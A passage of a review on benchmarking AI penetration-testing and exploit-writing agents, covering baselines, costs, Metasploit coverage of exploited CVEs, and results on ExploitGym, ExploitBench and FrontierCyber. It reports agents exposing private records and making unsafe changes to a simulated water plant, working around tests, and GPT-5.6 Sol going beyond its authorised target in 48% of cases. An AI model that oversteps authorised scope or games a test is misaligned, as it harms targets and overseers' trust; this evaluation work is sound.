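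Researchers typically ran each model five times. The review's text gives a range of one to six runs, but its table includes a study with ten, and four prototypes have no number. Only half of the papers gave a limit on run length. These limits ranged from 15 to 60 steps, or from ten minutes to 48 hours.

Ten of the 18 prototypes had no baseline, and only one study compared its agent with human testers. All of the papers reported success rates, but only six tracked partial progress and ten gave costs in dollars. In every paper, the agent's own developers analysed its errors.

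Happe and Cito recommend the following:

- Run each model at least five times, with a limit of at least 32 steps.
- Include one leading model and one whose weights are public, and a small model if possible.
- Provide a human or automated baseline, with enough detail about its configuration for others to repeat it.
- Vary names, passwords and file paths between runs, and put marker strings in the testbed so that others can detect it in training data.
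- Include attacks with several dependent steps, and define each step by its result instead of by the command used.
- Report success for each task and model, as well as costs and command errors.

The minimum of five runs has a weak basis. Happe and Cito took it from the average of the papers they reviewed, so it reflects common practice rather than statistical need. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail all five attempts 33% of the time, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it cannot solve the task.

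The field has grown quickly since then. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* covers 81 works, including 19 benchmarks. But *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a broader survey from August 2026, still found few comparisons with humans or with a language model alone, and few measures of safety or reproducibility.

### Choosing a baseline

There is no single best baseline, because each answers a different question.

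| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Metasploit alone | Does the agent do more than software that runs known exploits by fixed rules? |
| Plain coding agent with the same model | Does the specialised harness add anything? |
| Human expert working by hand | Is the agent as skilled as a professional? |
| Human expert with Metasploit and other tools | Would the agent do better than the testers an organisation can already hire? |

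A developer who claims that a new harness is better needs a plain coding agent as the baseline, because beating Metasploit would not support that claim. Someone who wants to know whether AI makes new attacks possible needs a baseline that doesn't use AI, which rules out the coding agent. Metasploit would work, but a script that also runs public exploits from other sources would be better.

Human baselines are the most persuasive but also the hardest to establish. Narisetty and Kore list results for the XBOW applications from several sources. A tester with 20 years' experience solved about 85% in 40 hours, a less senior tester solved 59%, and five testers combined solved 87.5%. Whether MAPTA's 76.9% is above or below human level therefore depends on which of these results it is compared with. The combined score resembles a pass@5, with five people in place of five attempts, so comparing it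 with a single agent run would be unfair.

Testing people without Metasploit is a good way to measure their skill, but it poorly represents the job because professionals use Metasploit every day. The few trials that put agents and professionals on the same network let both use ordinary tools.

### Cost, time and damage

An agent that succeeds often at great expense may be less useful than a cheaper one that succeeds less often. The simplest way to compare them is by cost per success, the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. GPT-4's attempts in the one-day test cost $3.52 on average, and 40% succeeded, so each success cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for half an hour of a human expert's time, at $50 an hour, and concluded that the agent was 2.8 times cheaper.

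The $25 figure is an assumption, since no human attempted the tasks. It is also based on the expert always succeeding within half an hour. The $8.80 figure excludes the time people spent setting up the agent and checking its work. Where a Metasploit module exists, running it instead costs almost nothing.

Mako's developers report $478.99 in model fees, or $4.61 per application, excluding the pay of anyone who worked on the tools. They also report a median of seven steps per solved application. Leaving out failed runs makes an agent look faster than it is, because the runs that used up all their steps are missing.

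Most benchmarks ignore the damage an agent does, although a professional tester has to keep the client's systems running and avoid looking at more private data than necessary. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small Stanford pilot by Ho, scored such harm separately from the number of vulnerabilities found. Four models each spent 30 minutes on a business website and 30 minutes on a simulated water-treatment plant. A program checked every 20 seconds whether the target still worked. Other checks counted the private records the agent exposed and the unsafe changes it made to the plant.

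| Model | Website: flaws found | Website: checks passed | Records exposed | Plant: flaws found | Plant: checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 of 11 | 100% | 21,619 | 2 of 10 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku | 7 of 11 | 65.5% | 4,659 | 8 of 10 | 17.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 of 11 | 100% | 0 | 1 of 10 | 100% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 of 11 | 100% | 0 | 1 of 10 | 100% |

The record counts include repeated views of the same record. Ho concludes that models that found more flaws also tended to do more harm. The table is consistent with that, but each result comes from a single run, and he warns against using the results to rank models. The table still shows why harm should be scored separately. Gemini Flash Lite did no harm on the website because it achieved nothing there, while GPT-5.1 Codex Mini exposed thousands of records without taking the site down.

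Harm is also difficult to quantify. Ho adds up the weighted violations in a run to get a risk load L, and the score is 1/(1 + L). Claude Haiku made an unsafe change to the water plant and still scored 0.61, compared with 0.69 for the models that made no such change. Exposing records on the website brought scores below 0.001. Few people would consider the water plant so much less important than a customer list. Ho chose the weights by hand and says future versions should calibrate them.

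The same measurements would be useful for Metasploit. Its old automatic mode could crash a target that an agent would have entered with one well-chosen module, but if both eventually got in, they would have the same success rate.

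## How published exploits compare with the vulnerabilities attackers use

Even a carefully scored test measures only how an agent does on vulnerabilities like those it includes. Many benchmarks draw vulnerabilities from Metasploit or other collections of ready-made exploits, so their scores are informative about real attacks only if attackers exploit similar vulnerabilities. Researchers can check this by comparing vulnerabilities that have Metasploit modules with records of what attackers exploit.

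### Precision and recall

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, made this comparison for all 192,035 CVEs published by the end of 2022. Of these, 1,905 had a Metasploit module. Four security organisations with sensors around the world supplied records of which vulnerabilities attackers had tried to exploit in the 30 days from 1 December 2022. The paper gives the results as percentages, which convert to roughly these counts:

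| | Attackers tried to exploit it | No recorded attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a Metasploit module | 1,150 | 755 | 1,905 |
| Has no module | 6,580 | 183,550 | 190,130 |
| Total | 7,730 | 184,305 | 192,035 |

Attackers exploited 1,150 of the 1,905 vulnerabilities that have a module, so precision is 60%. They exploited 7,730 vulnerabilities in total, so recall, the share of exploited vulnerabilities that have a module, is 15%.

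Attackers tried to exploit only 3.5% of the vulnerabilities without a module, so a vulnerability with one was about 17 times as likely to be attacked. A benchmark designer who picks modules at random will therefore get mostly vulnerabilities that attackers use. But exploited vulnerabilities without a module outnumbered those with one by nearly six to one.

These figures count attempts, including those that failed and those against machines that did not have the flaw. They also cover only one month. Attackers had probably targeted some of the 755 vulnerabilities in the top row in earlier years, so precision over a longer period would be higher.

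Recall may be lower than 15%. Most of the sensors detect an attack only if someone has written a signature for it, which is easier when the exploit is public. Attacks that use private exploits are therefore more likely to go unrecorded. The sensors are also mainly at the edge of networks, where they detect few attacks on industrial equipment or from inside a compromised machine.

### Predicting which vulnerabilities attackers will use

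Defenders often decide what to patch first by severity, as rated from 0 to 10 by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In their preprint *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), Allodi and Massacci tested whether severity or the existence of exploit code was a better guide to real attacks. They used the case-control method from medicine, in which researchers compare patients who have a disease with similar people who do not, to see whether a factor such as smoking is more common among the patients. Their cases were vulnerabilities in the security company Symantec's records of attacks. The comparison groups came from the US vulnerability database, from ExploitDB and from a collection of exploit kits, which are packages of attacks that criminals sell to each other. They controlled for the year, the software and the kind of damage, and repeated the random sampling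 400 times.

*A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* (Holm and Rodhe, 2020) summarises the results. Patching by severity score reduced risk by about 4%, no better than choosing vulnerabilities at random. Patching vulnerabilities with code in ExploitDB reduced it by up to 45%, and patching those in exploit kits, which criminals package themselves, reduced it by up to 80%. The study did not include Metasploit, which is more selective than ExploitDB but less selective than exploit kits.

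*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) used 16 facts about a vulnerability to estimate the probability that attackers would exploit it within a year of its disclosure. The third version of EPSS, from 2023, estimates the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days. It uses 1,477 facts, including whether exploit code exists in ExploitDB, on GitHub or in Metasploit. Published exploit code affects the forecast more than any other class of information.

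Jacobs and colleagues compared EPSS with several simpler rules for choosing what to patch, again using the attacks of December 2022. One was to patch everything in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.7 or higher | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Lets an attacker run code | 11.4% | 48% |
| In the US government's catalogue | 53.2% | 5.9% |
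| Has a Metasploit module | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| EPSS probability of 36% or higher | 78.5% | 67.8% |

On both measures, a Metasploit module was a better sign of current attacks than a listing in the government's catalogue. EPSS did better still, so a benchmark designer might choose vulnerabilities with high EPSS scores to make the tasks more realistic. That would bring back some of Metasploit's bias, because having a module raises a vulnerability's score. For the same reason, a high score for a vulnerability with a module is not independent evidence that attackers exploit it. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), FIRST, which publishes the scores, does not share the model or its data, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores without the Metasploit input.

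### The US government's catalogue

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV). The catalog had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, including 245 added that year, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). It had 1,590 on 10 May 2026, according to *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), an automatically updated dashboard.

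Beardsley (2026), who used to run the catalogue and was earlier the technical manager of Metasploit, explains in *KEVology* how the agency selects entries. A vulnerability needs a CVE identifier, a practical fix or workaround, evidence that someone has exploited it, and some relevance to US civilian government. Many exploited vulnerabilities fail one of these conditions, so the catalogue is reliable but incomplete.

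Beardsley found a Metasploit module for 464 of the 1,488 entries as of 14 January 2026, or 31%. He found a template for the Nuclei scanner for 398, and 235 had both. A baseline that used both tools would therefore cover 627 entries, or 42%, although a template may only confirm that a flaw exists.

The 31% is about twice the figure Jacobs and colleagues found, mainly because the lists of exploited vulnerabilities differ so much. In December 2022 the sensors recorded attempts on almost 8,000 vulnerabilities, while the government's catalogue had fewer than 900. GCVE, a site that compares such catalogues, lists one with 1,307 entries and another with 2,803. Any recall figure for Metasploit therefore applies only to the list used to calculate it.

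If test designers drew tasks at random from a list of exploited vulnerabilities, the share of tasks with a Metasploit module (c in the formula for a standalone run) would equal Metasploit's recall on that list, which is 15% for the sensor data and 31% for the KEV. The share may have been as low as 7% in the Illinois one-day test, which was probably too hard for Metasploit. It is 100% for AutoPenBench's CVE tasks, which are probably too easy for it.

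### What contributors leave out

Metasploit's contributors prefer flaws that give an attacker control of a machine over the network. Among Metasploit's modules for KEV vulnerabilities, Beardsley counts 444 exploit modules, 97 auxiliary modules and seven for use after a break-in. He was surprised to find so few in the last group, because the KEV catalogue contains many flaws that help only an intruder who is already inside.

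By his count, only 483 of the 1,488 entries let an attacker take over a system from the network with no login and no action by the victim. Many others are browser flaws, which an attacker can exploit only when someone visits a malicious page, or ways to gain higher privileges on a machine that is already compromised.

Experts have also classified 424 of the entries by how attackers use them. In 257 of these, attackers exploit an application that is open to the internet or use the flaw to run commands. About 60% of those 257 have a Metasploit module or Nuclei template, compared with 34% of the other 167. Frameworks therefore best represent attacks on exposed servers.

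Over a third of the KEV entries in the May 2026 dashboard (552 of 1,590) are for Microsoft, Apple and Cisco products. Many Windows flaws have modules but would not fit in a benchmark that runs its targets in containers, as AutoPenBench does. Exploits for phones are expensive to develop, and attackers tend to save them for individual targets such as journalists, so few become public.

Exploits for cloud services are harder to package as modules. A contributor normally needs a copy of the vulnerable software to write and test a module, but customers of a cloud service do not get one. The provider can also fix a flaw for everyone at once, after which a module for that flaw no longer works.

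Identity systems, which decide who may log in and with what rights, are often vulnerable because an organisation has set them up incorrectly. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes intruders who used such mistakes to issue certificates and create administrator accounts that bypassed the usual login checks. A mistake in one organisation's settings is not a flaw in a product, so it gets no CVE and would not appear in the table above or in a benchmark made of CVEs.

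### How intrusions begin

Records of vulnerabilities also leave out intrusions that involve no exploit. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent over 500,000 hours investigating attacks in 2025. Its report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), says exploits were the most common way attackers gained access for the sixth consecutive year. The table also includes SecurityWeek's figure for stolen credentials.

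| How the intruder got in | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% |
| Phone call that deceives an employee | 11% |
| Earlier compromise, often by another group | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Phishing email | 6% |

These are shares of the investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Other routes make up the remaining third.

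Verizon's annual study of data breaches gives almost the same share. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, 31% of breaches in the 2026 edition began with an exploit, up from 20% a year earlier, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says the edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and is the first in the study's 19-year history in which exploits ranked first. ComplexDiscovery reports a higher figure from IBM, 40% of incidents. The three companies see different victims, but their figures agree to within ten percentage points, which is fairly good evidence that about a third of intrusions begin with an exploit.

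Credential abuse is involved in more breaches than it starts. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 39% of breaches involved it at some stage. In attacks on cloud systems, Mandiant found that the most common ways in were deceptive phone calls (23%), compromises of other companies (17%) and stolen credentials (16%), according to HaystackID. An agent could do well on every CVE benchmark without being tested on the methods that start most intrusions.

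If every KEV entry were used in equally many intrusions, about 10% of intrusions would begin with a vulnerability that has a Metasploit module (Mandiant's 32% multiplied by the 31% of KEV entries with a module). But attackers use a few vulnerabilities against thousands of organisations and others against a handful of people. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 32%, depending on how many of the heavily used vulnerabilities have modules. A better estimate would require data on which vulnerability was used in each intrusion.

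### How often a ready-made exploit works

In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) tested the common claim that attackers no longer need skill because they can follow instructions and push buttons. They scanned 204 vulnerable machines in a cyber range, a simulated network for attack and defence exercises, and chose exploits that matched the scan results. Only eight of their 1,223 attempts succeeded (0.7%). They tried 45 modules, but all eight successes came from the same one, which exploits a Windows flaw from 2008. They concluded that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who could not tune them.

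Holm and Rodhe repeated the test on a larger scale with 1,179 machines and 194 modules. They included attacks that need a victim to open a file or visit a web page, and wrote software to imitate the victim's clicks. They restored each machine to a known state and checked that the attacker could reach it. Even so, 185 of 5,839 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, and 157 of the modules never worked.

| | Holm and Sommestad | Holm and Rodhe |
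|---|---|---|
| Machines | 204 | 1,179 |
| Modules tried | 45 | 194 |
| Modules that worked at least once | 1 | 37 |
| Attempts | 1,223 | 5,839 |
| Successful attempts | 8 (0.7%) | 185 (3.2%) |

The success rate is low partly because of how Holm and Rodhe counted attempts. Some modules have a separate variant for each version of the target and cannot detect which one fits, so the researchers tried every variant, and most of those attempts were bound to fail. But even if each pairing of a module with a machine is counted only once, at most 185 of the 4,945 pairings succeeded, which is under 4%.

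The main reason for failure in both studies was probably that the modules were not tuned. Holm and Rodhe changed only the settings that a module could not run without, as some automated attack tools do. One module had 52 settings, most of which require a good understanding of the target. Other attempts probably failed because the scanner had reported a flaw that was not there, the machine had extra protection, or the module did not support that edition of the product. For example, the module for the 2008 Windows flaw does not work on Windows Embedded, which has the same flaw. The success rate alone does not show how many failures each cause accounts for.

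These studies give a rough value for r, the chance that a selected module works. Holm and Rodhe tried a module only where the scanner had reported a vulnerability that the module listed, so c and s were both close to 1 and r was at most 4%. On a benchmark whose designers have checked every exploit, r is close to 1. Choosing tasks that have modules therefore makes a benchmark easier than a real network, because every task has an exploit and every exploit works. It also removes the cases where an agent could add most to Metasploit by finding out why the right module failed and adjusting it.

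A low success rate per attempt does not necessarily mean few break-ins, because an attacker needs only one exploit to work on each machine. Holm and Rodhe made about five attempts per machine, and their 185 successes could have compromised up to 16% of the machines. Holm and Helgeson tested four automated tools in a cyber range for *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*. Lore compromised 97% of the machines on average, Caldera 7% and Infection Monkey none. These are percentages of machines rather than attempts, but they show how widely the results of standalone runs can vary.

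### The case for testing on old exploits

Old, public exploits remain useful to attackers because organisations patch slowly. Jacobs and colleagues cite a study of hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities each month. If it chose which ones to fix at random, just over half would still be open after four months. A quarter of the companies fixed less than 6.6% a month, and even at 6.6%, about half would still be open after ten months.

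The agency also keeps adding old vulnerabilities to the KEV. In December 2025 it added an industrial router flaw that has a 2018 identifier. The security company Cyble counted 60 to 70 older vulnerabilities among the additions in both 2023 and 2024, and more in 2025. Beardsley expects attackers to keep using Log4Shell and Heartbleed for years, because thousands of products contain the affected components and many owners do not know the components are there. Both vulnerabilities are among AutoPenBench's 11 CVE tasks.

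Attackers also use testers' tools. Cobalt Strike's main payload was the malware that Mandiant found most often for five consecutive years, until it dropped to fourth place in 2025. An attacker who does not care which organisation to break into can also use unreliable exploits, because an exploit that works on 3% of machines will still compromise about 30 of every thousand.

Tests built on Metasploit modules therefore measure a real threat. An agent that can scan many networks, recognise old software and run the right module could do much of what ordinary criminals do, faster and at lower cost. The tests are much weaker evidence about espionage groups, which tend to use unpublished flaws.

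### From disclosure to attack

The time between disclosure and attack determines how long defenders have to patch. Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was −7 days, meaning that attackers struck on average a week before the patch came out. A single very early attack can skew this mean. If attackers first use nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though defenders had three days to patch nine of the ten flaws.

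Metasploit's contributors can publish a module within days when a flaw is in the news. Beardsley lists a flaw in a Fortinet firewall product whose module, CVE entry and KEV entry all appeared on the same day in November 2025. Log4Shell and a 2025 flaw in Microsoft SharePoint each had a module three days after the CVE entry. These are among the fastest cases. More often, a public exploit comes out well before the KEV entry, sometimes years before.

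This order makes it hard to tell whether modules follow attacks or cause them. Beardsley thinks news of real attacks prompts both the KEV entry and the public exploit. But when a module is years older than the first known attack, criminals may have used or copied it. If so, modules predict attacks partly because they make attacks easier, and Metasploit's precision is not due only to contributors choosing vulnerabilities well.

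AI could shorten the time to exploit because a model can work from a patch or a CVE description without waiting for a published exploit. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR*, Verizon says AI has cut this time from months to hours in some cases. But CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on AI, though they expect new models to increase exploitation further. Kutscher also does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Both companies' data end in 2025, so they cannot show the effect of the stronger exploit-writing models released in 2026.

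Slower patching can increase a company's exposure more than faster exploit writing does. Suppose a public exploit appears 10 days after disclosure and a company patches after 40 days, so it is exposed for 30 days. If a model writes the exploit in one day, the exposure grows to 39 days. If the exploit still takes 10 days but the company patches two weeks later, the exposure grows to 44 days. Verizon found that the average time to patch had increased by almost two weeks.

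AI may have a larger effect on vulnerabilities for which nobody would otherwise have written an exploit. In 2022, the CVE catalogue grew by 25,068 entries, while Metasploit gained exploits for only 94 vulnerabilities and GitHub for 1,591. Attackers may be willing to spend a few dollars in model fees on flaws in little-used software, most of which were not worth a skilled person's time. If they start using models this way, many vulnerabilities will move from the table's largest cell, with no module and no attacks, to the one with attacks but no module. Metasploit's recall would then fall even if its contributors kept up their pace.

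Contributors can also use models to write modules, which could raise recall again if the modules work. Beardsley warns that many AI-generated exploits already circulating are broken. Metasploit's reviewers filter out most of these, so a module is still much better evidence of a working exploit than a file on GitHub.

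## Tests in which the agent must write the exploit

Most vulnerabilities have no Metasploit module, so an attacker has to write the exploit. Three tests published in May and June 2026 measure whether AI agents can do this. ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the agent a known flaw, so they are tests of one-day exploitation, while FrontierCyber usually requires the agent to find the flaw itself.

### What a module spares the agent

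If a flaw is in how a program handles memory, getting from the CVE entry to a working attack takes roughly five stages. The exploit writer finds an input that reaches the faulty code, then triggers the flaw, which often crashes the program. Next they turn the crash into limited control, such as reading or changing a small part of the program's memory. They extend that control past whatever barrier confines it, and finally use it to run code of their choice.

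The first two stages often require no understanding of the flaw, because a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs, can complete them. The later stages are much harder because operating systems and browsers have protections against them. Some move the program's contents to unpredictable places in memory, some detect tampering, and sandboxes limit what a compromised part of a program can reach. A Metasploit module already handles all of this for the versions it supports, so an agent with the module only has to choose and configure it.

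### ExploitGym, with protections off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws that developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 use flaws in 161 open-source projects such as FFmpeg, which processes video. Most of those flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Another 185 tasks use flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and 193 use flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of the kernel flaws come from a Google contest in which people submitted working exploits, and the rest come from a fuzzing service.

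The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so the first two stages are already done. By default it does not receive the patch. It can install ordinary software packages but cannot search the web. To succeed, it must retrieve a random flag that only code with forbidden privileges can read. A second AI agent then checks that the exploit used the described flaw rather than an easier one nearby.

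The researchers can turn each protection on or off separately. For ordinary programs, the protections are randomized memory addresses and a check for overwritten data. For V8, they are randomized addresses and the sandbox. For the kernel, they are randomized addresses and limits on how much of the kernel an unprivileged program can reach. In the main test, all protections were off, and each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task. The researchers then turned the protections on and reran the tasks each agent had solved.

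| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) | Solved again with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

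Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13.4%. With protections on, Mythos Preview lost 71% of its successes and GPT-5.5 lost 82%. Some of that loss is probably chance, since an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice. But variation as large as that between Codex's two passes through the XBOW applications would explain only a fraction of it.

The gap between the two best models was also wider with the protections on. On V8, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27 without them and by 17 to 3 with them.

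Much of Mythos Preview's overall lead comes from the rule that agents must use the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in total and GPT-5.5 captured 210. GPT-5.5 reached 90 of its flags through other flaws, usually more useful ones that it noticed while studying the intended one. The rule makes sense for comparing agents on the same problem, but an attacker could use any flaw that works.

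The figure of 157 is also slightly doubtful for two reasons. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the other models did not get. Claude was also the only judge for the Mythos Preview runs, which Anthropic carried out, whereas most other runs had two AI judges, with people settling disagreements. When Wang and colleagues checked the judges against human experts on 58 cases, Claude made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit for the wrong flaw, so the figure may be a few too high.

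Nobody knows the highest possible score. Some crashes that fuzzers find may be impossible to exploit, and the researchers do not have a working exploit for every task, whereas CVE-Bench does. All their runs together, including some that lasted six hours, solved 239 tasks, so at least that many are solvable without protections. The longer runs also show that the time limit affects strong models more. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving tasks after two hours.

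GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $259 for each working exploit, counting failed attempts. The researchers had special access to models without the usual safety filters. When they restored OpenAI's filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

### ExploitBench's five tiers

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives credit for partial progress, much as AutoPenBench does with its milestones. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, whose normal protections stay on throughout. Agents receive the patch, which shows where the flaw was, but no input that triggers it. The tasks therefore start one or two stages earlier than ExploitGym's.

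The researchers defined 16 capabilities and grouped them into five tiers, with Tier 1 at the top. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run, and was credited with anything it achieved in any run. The table covers four of the nine models and gives the number of flaws on which each one reached each tier. For Tier 1, it counts only the highest capability, running code.

| Tier | What the agent has shown | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
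|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | It can trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| 3 | It has some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | It has some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | It can run code of its choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Average cost per run | $203.93 | $51.40 | $28.04 | $0.81 |

Tier 5 is not very informative, because the patch points to the faulty code. The sandbox was the main obstacle for the models that were publicly available in May 2026. Of those, only GPT-5.5 got past it, and only on two flaws. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, got past it on 21 flaws and then ran code on 18 of them.

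Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) reported higher numbers, with Mythos Preview reaching the top tier on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, explains that the 21 combines two sets of runs. In the second set, the harness sent a prepared message if the model had gone 50 turns without submitting an exploit, had used three quarters of its turns or was about to stop early. The magazine article says Mythos Preview received occasional human hints, but these messages were automatic.

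Mythos Preview reached the top on 18 flaws without the messages and on 16 with them. Together the two sets cover 21 flaws, so 13 are in both. Because the 21 combines both sets, it is a result for six attempts per flaw and does not show that the messages helped. The model's average score also barely changed. AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that on the 18 May leaderboard the model averaged 9.55 of the 16 capabilities without the messages and 9.90 with them.

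GPT-5.5 never reached the top tier in the standard harness, with or without the automatic messages. It did so only in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, on one flaw in Lee and Brumley's paper and on two in the leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues describe. Codex also cut the average cost to $10 per run. The messages raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached Tier 3 from 13 to 22, but halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors.

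A program does all the scoring. It runs each exploit three times, with new secret values and a new memory layout, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. In the runs without messages, 429 submissions contained a fixed memory address, and none earned credit from it. An agent therefore can't score by copying the numbers from a published exploit, although it could still remember the method. Lee and Brumley found that the agents drew on known techniques, much as human researchers do.

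In at least one case, Mythos Preview went further than the published work. The known exploits for a 2023 flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed a more reliable plan with one exploit's author, but they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that unpublished plan.

Accounts differ on who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Lee and Brumley write that they ran all the experiments themselves and that Anthropic supplied only credits for using its models. They published transcripts for the publicly available models, which do not include Mythos Preview, so outsiders cannot easily check that model's 18 successes.

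Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that people should not extrapolate the results to other kinds of software, such as web applications. Experts have audited Chrome for years, and exploiting it takes skills that an attack on a website may not need. The ExploitBench paper adds that a laboratory exploit is not yet a usable attack. A real attacker may not know the target's exact version and may have to avoid detection, and the benchmark does not test an agent under either condition.

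### Newer models and newer flaws

The scores from May are already out of date. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave results for several newer models. OpenAI's own models ran without their usual safeguards.

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | ExploitBench-style test with flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% | Not given |
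| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% | 39.0% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the two papers, partly because OpenAI reports each model's best result at any level of effort, while Wang and colleagues used one level per model. Still, the change on ExploitBench is too large for such differences to explain. In May, no publicly available model using the standard harness could exploit any of the 41 flaws to run code. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, so the benchmark cannot distinguish it from a stronger model.

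The research organisation Epoch AI notes that models scored so close to the maximum on older cyber tests that it was hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. The difference was clear on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

OpenAI was concerned that its models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a similar test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. The models may have remembered some of the older flaws, but the new ones may also have been harder. According to Cheng and colleagues, ExploitBench took its 41 flaws from a tracker of V8 exploits, so human experts had probably exploited many of them already, whereas a set of recent flaws can include some that nobody will ever exploit. Astra's 39.0% is a better guide than its 100% to what an agent could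 do with new V8 flaws.

An agent that can't succeed at a hard or impossible task may also look for a way around the test. OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym to check for this. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was authorised to attack in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

### FrontierCyber and difficulty without an answer key

Both benchmarks give the agent a flaw, whereas Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, released in June 2026, gives it a working system and a goal. The targets include phones, routers, databases and software that processes images or spreadsheets. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and usually leaves the system's normal defences in place. The agent might start with an ordinary app on a phone and have to steal a file that the app isn't allowed to read. As in most other tests, it proves success by producing a hidden string. Some tasks use an old software version with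 a known vulnerability, and Irregular labels these separately because they do not test discovery.

Nobody knows in advance how to solve most of the tasks, so Irregular has to estimate their difficulty. Its staff consider how much of the code the agent can see, how thoroughly others have searched it for flaws, how often they have found any, how many steps an attack would probably take and which protections it would have to get past. For a phone, they start with the score for the most similar software, such as a browser, and adjust it for the entry point, the goal and the device. They then rate each task Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. After the runs, they compare these predictions with what the models achieved.

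Tests can also credit partial progress. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are installed. If the name appears in the agent's reasoning during an attack through the browser, the agent has probably found a real vulnerability, even if it never reaches the goal.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same version of the test.

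| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 tasks | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

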